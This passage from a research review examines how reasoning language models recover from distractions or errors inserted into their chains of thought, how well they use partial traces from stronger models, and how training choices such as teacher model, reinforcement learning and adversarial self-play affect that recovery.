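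Expressing doubt therefore seems to be one way models recover, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. In the failures that Yang and colleagues read, models expressed doubt about the wrong things, and in the silent corrections they expressed none, so counting phrases like "wait" in a model's traces would be a poor way to estimate how well it recovers.

### The cost of recovery

A model that recovers may have to write much more text to do so, which makes it slower and more expensive. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each disturbed trace, excluding the inserted text, with that of the original. They found a median increase across the nine models of 158% after a Wikipedia paragraph, 35% after an unrelated sentence and 16% after a wrong step. A correct step from another model added about 6%.

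Two models make the averages much higher. R1-Qwen-1.5B's traces grew by 665% after a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much as before even when the inserted step was correct, so something other than recovery must have affected the length of its traces. Paraphrasing shortened seven models' traces by 22 to 62%.

Recovery rates don't show how much longer a model's trace becomes after a disturbance. R1-Qwen-14B and R1-Qwen-32B both recovered from Wikipedia paragraphs in at least 94% of cases at every insertion point, but traces grew by 54% for the 14B model and 159% for the 32B model. In a system that limits trace length, a slow recovery could become a failure.

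### Corrupted steps in short solutions

The tests so far cover open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models, including much larger ones and closed commercial ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had to complete partial solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. These solutions came from the dataset, not from the models' own traces, and the full solutions had only 3 to 10 steps.

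For each kind of corruption, the researchers used 100 problems and calculated a robustness ratio, which is accuracy after the corrupted partial solution divided by accuracy after the correct one. Ministral 3B, for example, solved 80% of problems from correct partial solutions and 22% from ones with an arithmetic error, a ratio of 0.275. The slope in the table is how much this ratio is estimated to rise when a model has ten times as many parameters.

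| Corruption | Example | Average ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 9 × 4 = 15 | 0.803 | 0.194 |
| Changed units | 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes | 0.905 | 0.065 |
| False claim by an authority | The problem's author thinks that 40 + 5 = 4 | 0.965 | 0.026 |
| Skipped steps | A demand for the answer halfway through | 0.974 | 0.031 |
| Extra steps | Remarks about birth years in an age problem | 0.991 | 0.006 |

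Arithmetic errors lowered accuracy the most, and larger model size helped most against them. Accuracy fell by 58 points for Ministral 3B, 56 for Gemma 3 4B and 7 for GPT-5.2, but did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini typically continued calculating from the wrong number, while Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the error and corrected it.

The slopes are approximate because three companies do not publish their models' sizes, so Aravindan and Kejriwal used guesses of 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters for most of the closed models. Even small models coped with extra steps, which left larger ones almost no room to do better, so the flat slope for that test doesn't show that size is useless. The result for changed units partly reflects the scoring, since many questions didn't specify a unit and a correct answer in seconds could count as wrong.

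This test also gives some evidence on whether scores predict recovery. With correct partial solutions, 12 of the 13 models scored 95 to 99%. When the partial solutions contained an arithmetic error, the same 12 scored 39 to 99%. The rank correlation between the two conditions, calculated from the published table, is 0.63, above the 5% significance threshold of about 0.56 for 13 models. But it depends on the three models that scored lowest with correct partial solutions. Among the other ten, the correlation is 0.14, and many of their scores with correct partial solutions differ by a single problem.

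The models received a correct start in the clean condition, so their scores there are not quite benchmark scores. The scores still suggest that a nearly saturated test can identify some fragile small models but cannot rank the rest.

### Differences in design

The four main tests differ in almost every respect that could affect recovery.

| Test | Inserted text | Insertion point | Model's own earlier work | Measure of success |
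|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Filler, or 10 to 100% of another trace | Start | None | Accuracy on all questions |
| Li and Goyal | Usually 20% of another trace | 0 to 80% | Kept up to the insertion point | Accuracy on problems the model can solve |
| Von Recum and colleagues | Usually one step | 10 to 90% | Almost all kept | At least 5 of 8 continuations correct |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Usually one step or remark | Within a short solution | None | Accuracy relative to a correct partial solution |

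The length of the insertion probably explains much of the difference in overall recovery. Li and Goyal tested five of the same models as von Recum and colleagues, and both studies inserted irrelevant text at similar points. The table gives the percentage of continuations that recovered.

| Model | 20% of another trace, inserted at 20% | One unrelated sentence, at 10% | One unrelated sentence, at 30% |
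|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 66.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 81.5 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 77.0 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.5 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 96.6 | 92.0 |

All five models recovered more often from the single sentence, by about 17 to 18 points on average. The two sets of problems differed, but both contained only problems that every model in the study had solved. Li and Goyal's transition phrase may also contribute to the difference, because it comes before the distraction, whereas the "Wait" that helped models in the other tests came after it.

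The choice of test also changes how well benchmark scores seem to predict recovery. The models' mathematics scores, which set their order in the table, have a rank correlation of 0.3 with recovery from the long passage, 0.9 with recovery from the sentence at 10% and 0.4 with recovery from the sentence at 30%. With only five models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.9 occurs by chance about one time in twelve, so none of these figures is good evidence by itself.

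Counting success by majority explains less of the difference, because the percentages in the table are apparently based on single continuations and are still high. Majority counting does raise the scores of fairly reliable models. If all problems were equally hard, a model that recovers on 80% of tries would pass about 94% of problems.

Yang and colleagues' measure includes questions that a model cannot solve even when its reasoning is undisturbed, which lowers the absolute figures. This cannot explain the advantage of small models, since larger models solve more questions to begin with.

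### Model size and insertion point

Li and Goyal inserted the same kind of distraction at different points, and their results are the strongest evidence that the two camps can both be right. Three of the models they tested allow an unusually clean comparison by size, because all three learned from DeepSeek-R1 and have similar base models. The figures are recovery rates on the shared mathematics set.

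| Insertion point | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.0 | 48.5 | 21.0 |
| 20% | 66.0 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 40% | 64.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 |
| 60% | 67.0 | 82.5 | 90.5 |
| 80% | 62.0 | 80.5 | 88.5 |

The largest model recovered less than half as often as either smaller one when its reasoning was disturbed at the start of the trace, but most often when it was disturbed 80% of the way through. Each figure is based on 200 problems, so chance cannot explain a reversal this large. Yang and colleagues tested only the start, where small models do better, and von Recum and colleagues tested only later points, where this family's larger models do better.

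One plausible reason is that larger models follow the text they are given more consistently. When that text is only a distraction, they continue it, as Yang and colleagues observed. When the distraction comes later in the trace, the text also includes a lot of sound work on the right question, which they can return to.

Li and Goyal's experiment that kept the model's original first paragraph before the distraction partly supports this. Recovery at 0% was 89.0% for the 1.5B model, 91.5% for the 7B model and 74.5% for the 32B model. The gap between the smallest and largest models shrank from 23 points to 14.5. The exact size of this change is uncertain because of unexplained differences between that experiment and the original test.

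On the individual problem sets, Li and Goyal also tested distractions twice as long. At the start of the trace, doubling the length cut the 1.5B model's recovery from 24.0% to 11.6%, while the 32B model's stayed low, at 8.4% and 10.8%. The small model's advantage almost disappeared, as it did when Yang and colleagues lengthened their irrelevant passages. In this family, size protects against longer distractions once the model has done some of its own reasoning. At the 60% insertion point, the longer distractions reduced the 1.5B model's recovery from 38.8% to 24.0%, while the 32B model's rose slightly, from 58.0% to 62.0%.

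Other model families don't show the same reversal. Qwen3-1.7B recovered more often than Qwen3-32B at every insertion point, although its lead fell from 64.5 points at the start to 15.5 at 80%. The smaller model's recovery rate was already so close to 100% that a larger model could hardly have overtaken it. OpenThinker3-1.5B's lead over the 7B version grew from 7.5 points at the start to 11 at 80%. Insertion point can therefore reconcile the conflicting findings on model size for the R1-Qwen models, but not for models in general.

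No study has varied the length of the inserted text, its position and the model's size together while keeping the problems and scoring the same. A direct test would put the single unrelated sentence at the start of a trace, and the long irrelevant passages after most of the model's own work, in several model families. It would also need to test irrelevant text and plausible errors separately. The best evidence on the effect of size in very large models comes from tests with arithmetic mistakes in short solutions, and these models might respond differently to a long distraction.

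## Using a stronger model's partial reasoning

Li and Goyal also measured guidability, which is how well a model uses helpful outside text. They took problems the model rarely or never solves alone, gave it the start of a stronger model's trace, and measured the share it then solved. They conclude that correct guidance does not let models solve problems beyond their own ability, but the evidence for this ceiling is fairly weak. Benchmark scores predict how models rank on guidability better than how they rank on recovery, at least when all models face the same problems.

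### The guidability test

Li and Goyal tested each model on problems it had solved at most once in eight unaided tries. They started the weaker model's thinking block with the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a stronger model's trace for the same problem and scored the weaker model's final answer, as in the recoverability test. The stronger models, called guides, were DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B. The inserted text included none of the weaker model's own reasoning, because an early mistake in that reasoning could have hidden the effect of the guidance.

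*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 1989 AIME problem that illustrates how guidance can help. The task was to find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. The identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)² makes this easy, because with n = 28 the root is 784 + 84 + 1, or 869. If a stronger model finds the identity in the first fifth of its trace, a weaker model given that fifth only has to substitute a number. But the stronger model may instead spend that fifth on an approach it later drops, which would give the weaker model little help and might even mislead it.

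The mathematics results cover ten of the 15 models, because the other five failed too few problems to test. The coding results cover seven models. As with recovery, the shared set contains problems that every tested model solved at most once in eight tries, and each individual set contains one model's failures. A guidability score is the average over the four lengths of guidance.

### Results in mathematics and coding

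The table lists the ten models in order of mathematics benchmark score. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the share of partial traces in the individual set that already contained the correct answer.

| Model | Mathematics score | Guidability, shared set | Guidability, individual set | Answer already in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 3.0 | 28.4 | 25.6 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 21.8 |
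| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8 | 3.4 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3 | 4.1 | 29.8 | 23.3 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 5.7 | 32.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 6.1 | 29.9 | 18.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 6.0 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 | 10.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 9.1 | 20.6 | 13.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 9.2 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared mathematics problems on average. Even with 80% of a guide's trace, the best result was 14.2%, from R1-Qwen-32B. Scores were higher on the individual sets, up to 35.0%. Coding scores were also higher, from 20.9 to 47.3% on the shared set and from 36.2 to 56.4% on the individual sets.

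Li and Goyal found no advantage in guiding a model with traces from its own teacher. Qwen3-1.7B, which learned partly from Qwen3-235B, solved 25.6% of its problems with that guide, compared with 31.1% with QwQ-32B and 33.4% with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's traces helped more than the other guides' traces did, by about 2 points for its four direct students and about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and the two OpenThinker3 models, which had other teachers. These comparisons are rough because the guides' traces cover different numbers of problems.

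Li and Goyal argue that the guide's unfamiliar writing style is not what limits models on hard problems, because the same kind of guidance did almost no harm on problems the models always solve alone. This evidence is only partial, since a model can solve an easy problem without using the guide's text.

### Answers already in the trace

A guide may reach the answer well before the end of its trace and spend the rest checking it. A long enough portion of the trace then contains the answer, and the weaker model only has to copy it, a problem called answer leakage. Across the ten models, 18.6% of the partial traces in the individual mathematics sets contained the correct answer. In the averages below, calculated from the published tables, leakage and guidability rise together.

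| Share of the guide's trace | Guidability, shared set | Guidability, individual sets | Answer already in the trace, individual sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 | 15.0 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22.6 | 12.5 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

Li and Goyal call the mathematics scores "artificially inflated" for this reason. But leakage cannot explain all of the success. Average guidability on the individual sets was 26.7%, and even if the models had succeeded every time the answer was present, at least 8 of those percentage points would come from traces without the answer. The true figure is probably higher, because models sometimes failed when the trace contained the answer. With 80% of the guide's trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B had the answer in 46.2% of cases but solved only 43.0%. Li and Goyal report that models often rejected a correct answer and switched to a wrong approach.

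For coding, they used a different check, called answer-forcing. They closed the thinking block right after the guide's text, so the model had to write its program without further reasoning. If a model does as well this way as when it can continue reasoning, its own reasoning added nothing. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on its individual set with and without further reasoning.

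| Model | Coding score | 20% of trace, free to reason | 20% of trace, forced | 80% of trace, free to reason | 80% of trace, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 53.3 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 53.4 | 29.4 | 10.4 | 70.2 | 66.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 58.8 | 16.9 | 16.0 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 59.8 | 17.4 | 14.5 | 55.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.7 | 26.9 | 16.8 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
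| R1-Llama-8B | 76.0 | 27.4 | 17.5 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 77.7 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 76.4 | 75.3 |

The high coding scores are therefore due in large part to what the guide had already worked out. Li and Goyal go further, writing that forced answers match or beat free reasoning for most models when the portion of the trace is longer. But their table shows this for only three of the seven models at 80% of the trace, and for none at 60%. Those three, R1-Qwen-1.5B and its descendants DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, gained almost nothing from further reasoning, however much of the trace they were given. With 20% of the trace, the other four gained between 8 and 19 points from further reasoning.

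Scores under answer-forcing probably also overstate how often the guide's trace already contained the solution. A trace can describe an algorithm without containing finished code, and a model that turns that description into a working program has made real use of the guidance.

### Benchmark scores and the use of guidance

On the shared mathematics set, the rank correlation between benchmark score and guidability is 0.81, calculated from the published table. With ten models, a correlation above about 0.65 is significant at the 5% level, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. The main exception is R1-Llama-8B, which has the second-lowest benchmark score but the fourth-highest guidability. Without it, the correlation is 0.98.

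Model size does not explain the relationship between benchmark score and guidability, although it seemed to explain the one between benchmark score and recovery. The five smallest models, with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, rank in exactly the same order on both measures. Among the five larger models, the correlation is 0.9. Groups of five are small, but benchmark scores apparently provide information about guidability that size alone does not.

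Across the ten models, the rank correlation between recovery and guidability on the shared sets is −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero. A buyer who needs both abilities would therefore have to test for both. LIMO-32B recovered least often from distractions but came third in guidability, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered most often and came fifth.

On the individual sets, the correlation between benchmark score and guidability is −0.62, just short of the threshold. The likely reason it is negative is that a stronger model's set contains harder problems, since the set excludes the easier ones the model has already solved. A less likely explanation is that stronger models make worse use of guidance.

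The published figures allow a rough check. Li and Goyal used 914 partial traces at each length for R1-Qwen-1.5B and 478 for R1-Qwen-32B. The percentages for the shared set are all consistent with a total of 345 traces. These should also be in each model's individual set, because every model failed the shared problems. Subtracting the shared results from each model's individual results gives an estimate for its other problems.

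| Problems | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed by all ten models | 3.0% of 345 | 9.2% of 345 |
| Failed by this model but not by all ten | about 44% of 569 | about 57% of 133 |
| Whole individual set | 28.4% of 914 | 22.5% of 478 |

R1-Qwen-32B did better than the smaller model on both kinds of problem but had a lower overall score, because the very hard shared problems make up 72% of its set and only 38% of the smaller model's. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Across all ten models, the estimated success rate on problems outside the shared set ranges from 44% to 57%. Its correlation with benchmark score is 0.32, which is weak but no longer negative.

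Answer leakage adds to the effect. The answer appeared in 25.6% of the traces given to R1-Qwen-1.5B but only 11.2% of those given to R1-Qwen-32B, presumably because guides reach the answer sooner on easier problems. The rank correlation between benchmark score and leakage is −0.77, so weaker models had more chances to copy the answer.

In coding, the correlation between benchmark score and guidability is 0.54 on both kinds of set. With seven models, it would have to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance. The coding results are still consistent with those from the shared mathematics set. The seven models tested in both subjects also rank in nearly the same order by guidability in mathematics as in coding (rho = 0.86).

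The 0.81 correlation may partly reflect ordinary mathematical ability. A model that is better at mathematics is better at finishing any partly solved problem, and it may also be a little more likely to solve one of these problems without help. Either effect would produce a positive correlation even if all models understood the guide's text equally well. To isolate the benefit of guidance, one has to subtract each model's score on a fresh set of unguided attempts from its guided score.

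### The need for a fresh unguided run

Problems chosen because a model failed them tend to look easier the second time, because some of the failures were bad luck. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any one try. If it tries each problem eight times, it will solve about 503 of them at most once. Its average success rate on those 503 problems in those tries is about 8%. On a new try, it will solve about 20% of them, even without guidance.

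Real models show the same effect even after many more failures. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 60 AIME problems and found 25 that it failed on all 128 tries. In another 128 tries per problem, the unchanged model solved 7 of the 25, each exactly once. Across 110 such comparisons, the model solved an average of 17.6% of the previously unsolved problems on the second run. An experimenter who had given the model a hint before that run could easily have credited the hint for these solutions.

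Li and Goyal do not report a fresh unguided run, so an unknown part of their guidability scores comes from problems the models would have solved without guidance. This probably affects the individual sets more than the shared set. Ten models are much less likely than one to all fail by chance on a problem they can often solve, so most shared problems are likely to be hard for all of them.

An experiment with short hints shows how much the missing baseline can matter. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested each of five Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the competition problems it had failed in all 100 earlier tries. They measured the chance of at least one right answer in 50 new tries, with and without hints such as "use a tree diagram". All five models also wrote hints, and the hinted figures below are averages over the five writers,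 calculated from the published table.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Without hints | With hints | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18.4% | 19.1% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 16.6% | 18.7% | 2.1 points |
| 7 | 11.0% | 18.0% | 7.0 points |
| 14 | 12.6% | 18.3% | 5.7 points |
| 32 | 11.8% | 18.9% | 7.1 points |

With hints, all five models' results are almost the same. Compared with the fresh unguided run, the three larger models gained much more from the hints than the two smaller ones, even though the larger models' problems were harder. Benchmark performance rises with size in this family, so the result supports the positive correlation on Li and Goyal's shared set. However, it comes from a single family, and a one-sentence hint is a different kind of help from thousands of words of another model's reasoning.

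Labiad and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write better hints for the 32-billion-parameter one. They tested it on 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 tries. In 128 new tries, the larger model solved 39.2% of them at least once with hints and 19.0% without, so the hints account for only about half of the problems it solved with them.

The comparison with the unguided run also has to be fair. When Labiad and colleagues repeated an earlier hint experiment but let the unguided model sample its answers more freely, the reported advantage of hints largely disappeared.

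### The claimed ceiling

Li and Goyal base the ceiling mainly on the shared mathematics set, which contains only problems that all ten models fail. A low score on this set shows that guidance rarely helps models solve the hardest problems, but it is weaker evidence about problems that are only slightly too hard for a particular model. Guided models succeeded on those about half the time by the estimate above, though leakage and lucky retests contributed to that figure.

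An Apple study by Bachmann and colleagues supports the view that guidance can help a model solve more problems. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, increasing portions of traces by Qwen3-32B and by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 problems. They also gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B partial solutions based on the final write-ups of Qwen3-235B. In all these cases, accuracy rose quickly, with as little as 20% of the text, and the models answered questions they had previously failed. Qwen3-0.6B gained more from Qwen3-32B's traces than from GPT-OSS-20B's.

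This evidence is limited because the test did not separate out leaked answers or retry the failed problems without guidance. The write-ups are also much more compact than reasoning traces, so the first 20% of a write-up probably contains more of the solution than the first 20% of a trace.

The same paper suggests that the opening of a trace that ends correctly can still be poor guidance, because it may stop partway through an approach that fails. Bachmann and colleagues cut traces at many points, let the model continue 128 times from each cut, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The success rate rose sharply at a few key steps but fell sharply at others, often when the model had started on an approach that did not work. Such drops occurred in 41% of Qwen3-0.6B's correct traces and 18% of Qwen3-32B's.

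### Continuing a trace before the answer appears

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared answer-forcing with free continuation on the same partial traces. The guides ("providers") were GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3-4B. The weaker models ("receivers") were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, R1-Llama-8B and SmolLM3-3B. The researchers divided each guide's trace into ten segments of roughly equal length and gave the receiver the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. At each stage, the receiver either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning. It produced five answers, and the most common one counted.

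Cheng and colleagues compared the two conditions on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, looking at cases where the guide's answer was correct and the receiver answered correctly at some stage. With forced answers, in 94.5% of cases the receiver first succeeded at or after the point where the guide stated the answer. With free continuation, it first succeeded before that point in 88.1% of cases. A receiver that must answer at once can do little more than copy the guide's answer, but one that can keep reasoning often completes the solution itself.

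The 88.1% includes problems the receivers could solve alone, so it doesn't show that guidance extended their ability. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, solves 45.6% of the problems without help. A more relevant figure is the 494 cases Cheng and colleagues found in which the receiver failed without guidance but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer.

The published accuracies imply about 700 combinations of guide, receiver and problem in which the receiver fails alone, so the receiver succeeded before leakage in roughly 70% of them. This is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling. But the measure is generous, because the receiver got a new attempt at each longer portion of the trace and one lucky success was enough. "Failing alone" is also a looser condition than in Li and Goyal's test, since a model that answers correctly on one or two of five tries can still lose the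 vote. There was again no repeated unguided run.

Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify what the partial trace contributed in each of these 494 cases. About half of the traces mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful way to set up the problem, and about half supplied an intermediate result, such as a derived equation. The researchers checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 42, so the labels are approximate.

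Leakage is harder to define outside mathematics. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge, 64.4% of first successes came before the guide had stated the answer when receivers were forced to answer, probably because they already knew much of the material. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, an average of 82.8% of the parts had already appeared by the first success when receivers were forced to answer, compared with 37.7% when they could continue freely.

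Benchmark scores mattered little when receivers had to answer immediately on AIME. With Qwen3-4B as the guide, as the trace grew longer, all four receivers improved at almost the same rate, although their unaided scores ranged from 15.6% to 45.6%. Copying an answer takes little mathematical ability, so a test in which traces often leak the answer can make models look more alike than they are.

### Partial solutions that help little

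Other experiments found smaller gains, or losses. *Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models without special reasoning training on 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark. Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3.1-70B began each solution, and a smaller model finished it. The researchers chose where the first model stopped by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so tokens it was unsure of counted for more. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

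| Start of the solution | Finished by Gemma-3-1B | Finished by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (solved alone) | 36.3 | 47.8 |
| First 25%, by Gemma-3-4B | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| First 75%, by Gemma-3-4B | 55.3 | 63.8 |
| First 25%, by Llama-3.1-70B | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| First 75%, by Llama-3.1-70B | 42.0 | 50.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B did worse with a quarter of a solution from either the stronger Gemma model or the larger Llama model than with no help. Lu and colleagues attribute weak results to differences in style between model families. Gemma-3-1B fits that explanation, since it gained more from the Gemma solutions. But Llama-3.1-8B gained 16 points from three-quarters of the Gemma solutions and only 2 from three-quarters of the Llama solutions, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

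A simpler reason for the small gains is that many of the solutions were wrong. The two stronger models failed 32% and 39% of the problems when working alone, and Lu and colleagues kept all of their solutions. The smaller models therefore often received the beginning of a failed attempt. An AI system that passes work from one model to another would face the same risk, because it usually can't identify the sound partial solutions in advance.

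von Recum and colleagues tested a change of model as an addition to their study of disturbed reasoning. They took a trace that one model had begun, altered it about 30% of the way through, let a different model continue, and again counted success by majority. R1-Qwen-1.5B succeeded on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 67.1% when it continued those of the much stronger QwQ-32B, a gain of about 2 points. R1-Llama-8B gained nothing, with 94.0% on its own traces and 93.8% on QwQ-32B's.

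The model that finished a trace mattered far more than the one that began it. QwQ-32B solved 97.1% of problems when continuing R1-Qwen-1.5B's traces and 99.3% when continuing its own. But this test cannot show whether guidance lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve alone, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. R1-Qwen-1.5B evidently failed a third of them because it handled the rest of the disturbed trace badly, which a better opening could do little to fix.

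## Training experiments on what makes models recover or use help

LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, the two models that recovered least often from distractions, were trained very differently. LIMO-32B's developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 carefully chosen examples. AM-Thinking-32B's developers started from a close relative of that model, fine-tuned it on about 2.84 million examples and then added reinforcement learning. Finished models differ in base model, teacher, examples and training method all at once, so comparing them can suggest a cause, such as too little data for LIMO-32B or too much imitation for AM-Thinking-32B, but can't isolate it.

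In a controlled training experiment, researchers train several copies of one base model, vary a single factor, and test versions of each copy saved at intervals, called checkpoints. If two copies reach similar benchmark scores but recover at different rates, the varied factor probably caused the difference, which the benchmark scores do not reflect.

### The teacher's influence

Li and Goyal noticed that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 generally recovered less often than those distilled from QwQ-32B or the large Qwen3 models. To test whether the teacher was the reason, they picked QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and AM-Thinking-32B as teachers, which all have mathematics scores between 80.5% and 82.6%. AM-Thinking-32B recovers less than half as often as the other two. Li and Goyal collected each teacher's correct traces on MATH8K, a set of mathematics problems, and used them to fine-tune separate Qwen2.5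 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for each teacher.

The students of all three teachers scored similarly on MATH-500 and had similar guidability. But from training step 300 onward, AM-Thinking-32B's students recovered significantly less often than the others (p ≤ 0.005), wherever the distraction came in the trace. A repeat with 7-billion-parameter students showed the same gap at every checkpoint. Li and Goyal publish these results only as curves, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. They report no repeat runs with different random seeds, but finding the same result at three model sizes makes a fluke unlikely.

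Because every training trace was correct, the students can't have picked up the weakness by copying wrong answers. Li and Goyal conclude that it comes from the teacher's style of reasoning, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify which feature of that style matters. Trace length is one candidate, since a student that writes longer traces also faces longer distractions. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because doubling the length of the distraction had only a modest average effect on the finished models.

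The larger limitation is that only one of the three teachers was weak. The result shows that something in AM-Thinking-32B's traces harms recovery, but not that a student's recoverability rises steadily with its teacher's. A student can also recover more often than its teacher, as OpenThinker3-1.5B does compared with QwQ-32B.

Even so, this is the clearest evidence of why benchmark scores fail to predict recovery. The choice of teacher changed how well the students recovered but left their scores about the same.

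### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Li and Goyal next took the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students of AM-Thinking-32B at step 400, when fine-tuning had stopped helping, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on MATH8K. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts and which DeepSeek-AI also used for DeepSeek-R1.

Recoverability rose by 15.3 to 28.9%, the MATH-500 score by 5.4 to 7.6% and guidability by 8.3 to 8.7%. These are most likely percentage points, although the paper doesn't say so. The gain in recoverability closed the gap with the students of the other two teachers. Students that continued fine-tuning until step 500 did not improve in the same way, so a few more training steps can't explain the gains.

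Li and Goyal suggest that fine-tuning shows a model only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to failed attempts and "explicitly rewards recovery". They did not test this explanation, and "explicitly" is a little too strong, because GRPO rewards a correct final answer to a clean question. It rewards recovery only indirectly, when the model corrects its own mistake and gets the answer right.

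Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning in that the model learns from its own text rather than a teacher's. This could gradually replace the fragile style that the students had picked up. Fine-tuning a student on its own correct traces would help separate the two explanations, since it would remove the teacher's text without adding failures.

Two of the finished models are a useful check because their developers trained both from R1-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages, and recovery is measured on the shared sets.

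| Model | Mathematics score | Mathematics recovery | Coding score | Coding recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B (before) | 47.5 | 60.6 | 53.3 | 40.6 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B (after) | 55.3 | 82.4 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath-1.5B (after) | 54.8 | 88.0 | 59.8 | 74.6 |

In both cases, recovery rose by more than 20 points and the benchmark score rose by 5 to 8, similar to the results of the controlled runs. The improvement extended to coding, even though both training sets contain only math problems.

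However, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery. AM-Thinking-32B was trained with it on 54,000 mathematics and coding questions and still recovers in only a third of cases. The benefit may also be limited to recovery from irrelevant text, since DeepScaleR-1.5B recovered hardly more often than R1-Qwen-1.5B from the misleading steps that GPT-5 wrote.

### Small sets of selected examples

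LIMO-32B is based on the "less is more" idea that a few hundred excellent examples are enough to teach a model to reason. Its low recovery rate led Li and Goyal to ask whether small training sets harm recovery. They trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on four sets: the full MATH8K set with QwQ-32B's traces, the same set plus the LIMO examples, the LIMO examples alone, and 600 difficult problems with long traces.

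Training on the small sets made recovery erratic, though not always worse. Checkpoints from these sets with nearly the same benchmark score differed greatly in recoverability, while checkpoints from the two large sets varied little. The LIMO examples are probably not harmful in themselves, because adding them to the full set did not make recovery erratic.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of having few examples from the effect of how they were selected. That would require another run on 600 to 800 randomly drawn examples. The experiment also covers only one model size, and its results again appear only in a chart. Even so, it points to a practical problem. Developers usually choose which checkpoint to release by its benchmark score, which after training on a small set would leave recoverability largely to chance. LIMO-32B's poor result may partly reflect an unlucky checkpoint.

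All three experiments used Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, trained and tested on mathematics. They show that training can make recoverability and benchmark scores diverge in small models, but nobody has repeated them on models as large as leading commercial systems.

### Training on corrupted traces

Training models directly to recover might work much better than ordinary training if ordinary training improves recovery only as a by-product. Li and colleagues tried this with guided adversarial self-play (GASP), in which the same model acts as a "polluter" that damages reasoning and an "agent" that has to reach the right answer despite the damage.

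Each round starts from a problem the model solved in all four attempts before training. The model writes a correct trace, which the program cuts at 0, 25, 50 or 75% of its length. The polluter receives roughly the next tenth of the trace and edits it to make at least one mathematical statement false, such as by changing 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8. The agent continues from the damaged text. It earns a reward if its final answer is right, and the polluter earns one if the answer is wrong. The two roles alternate every five training steps, so the errors should become harder to spot as the agent improves.

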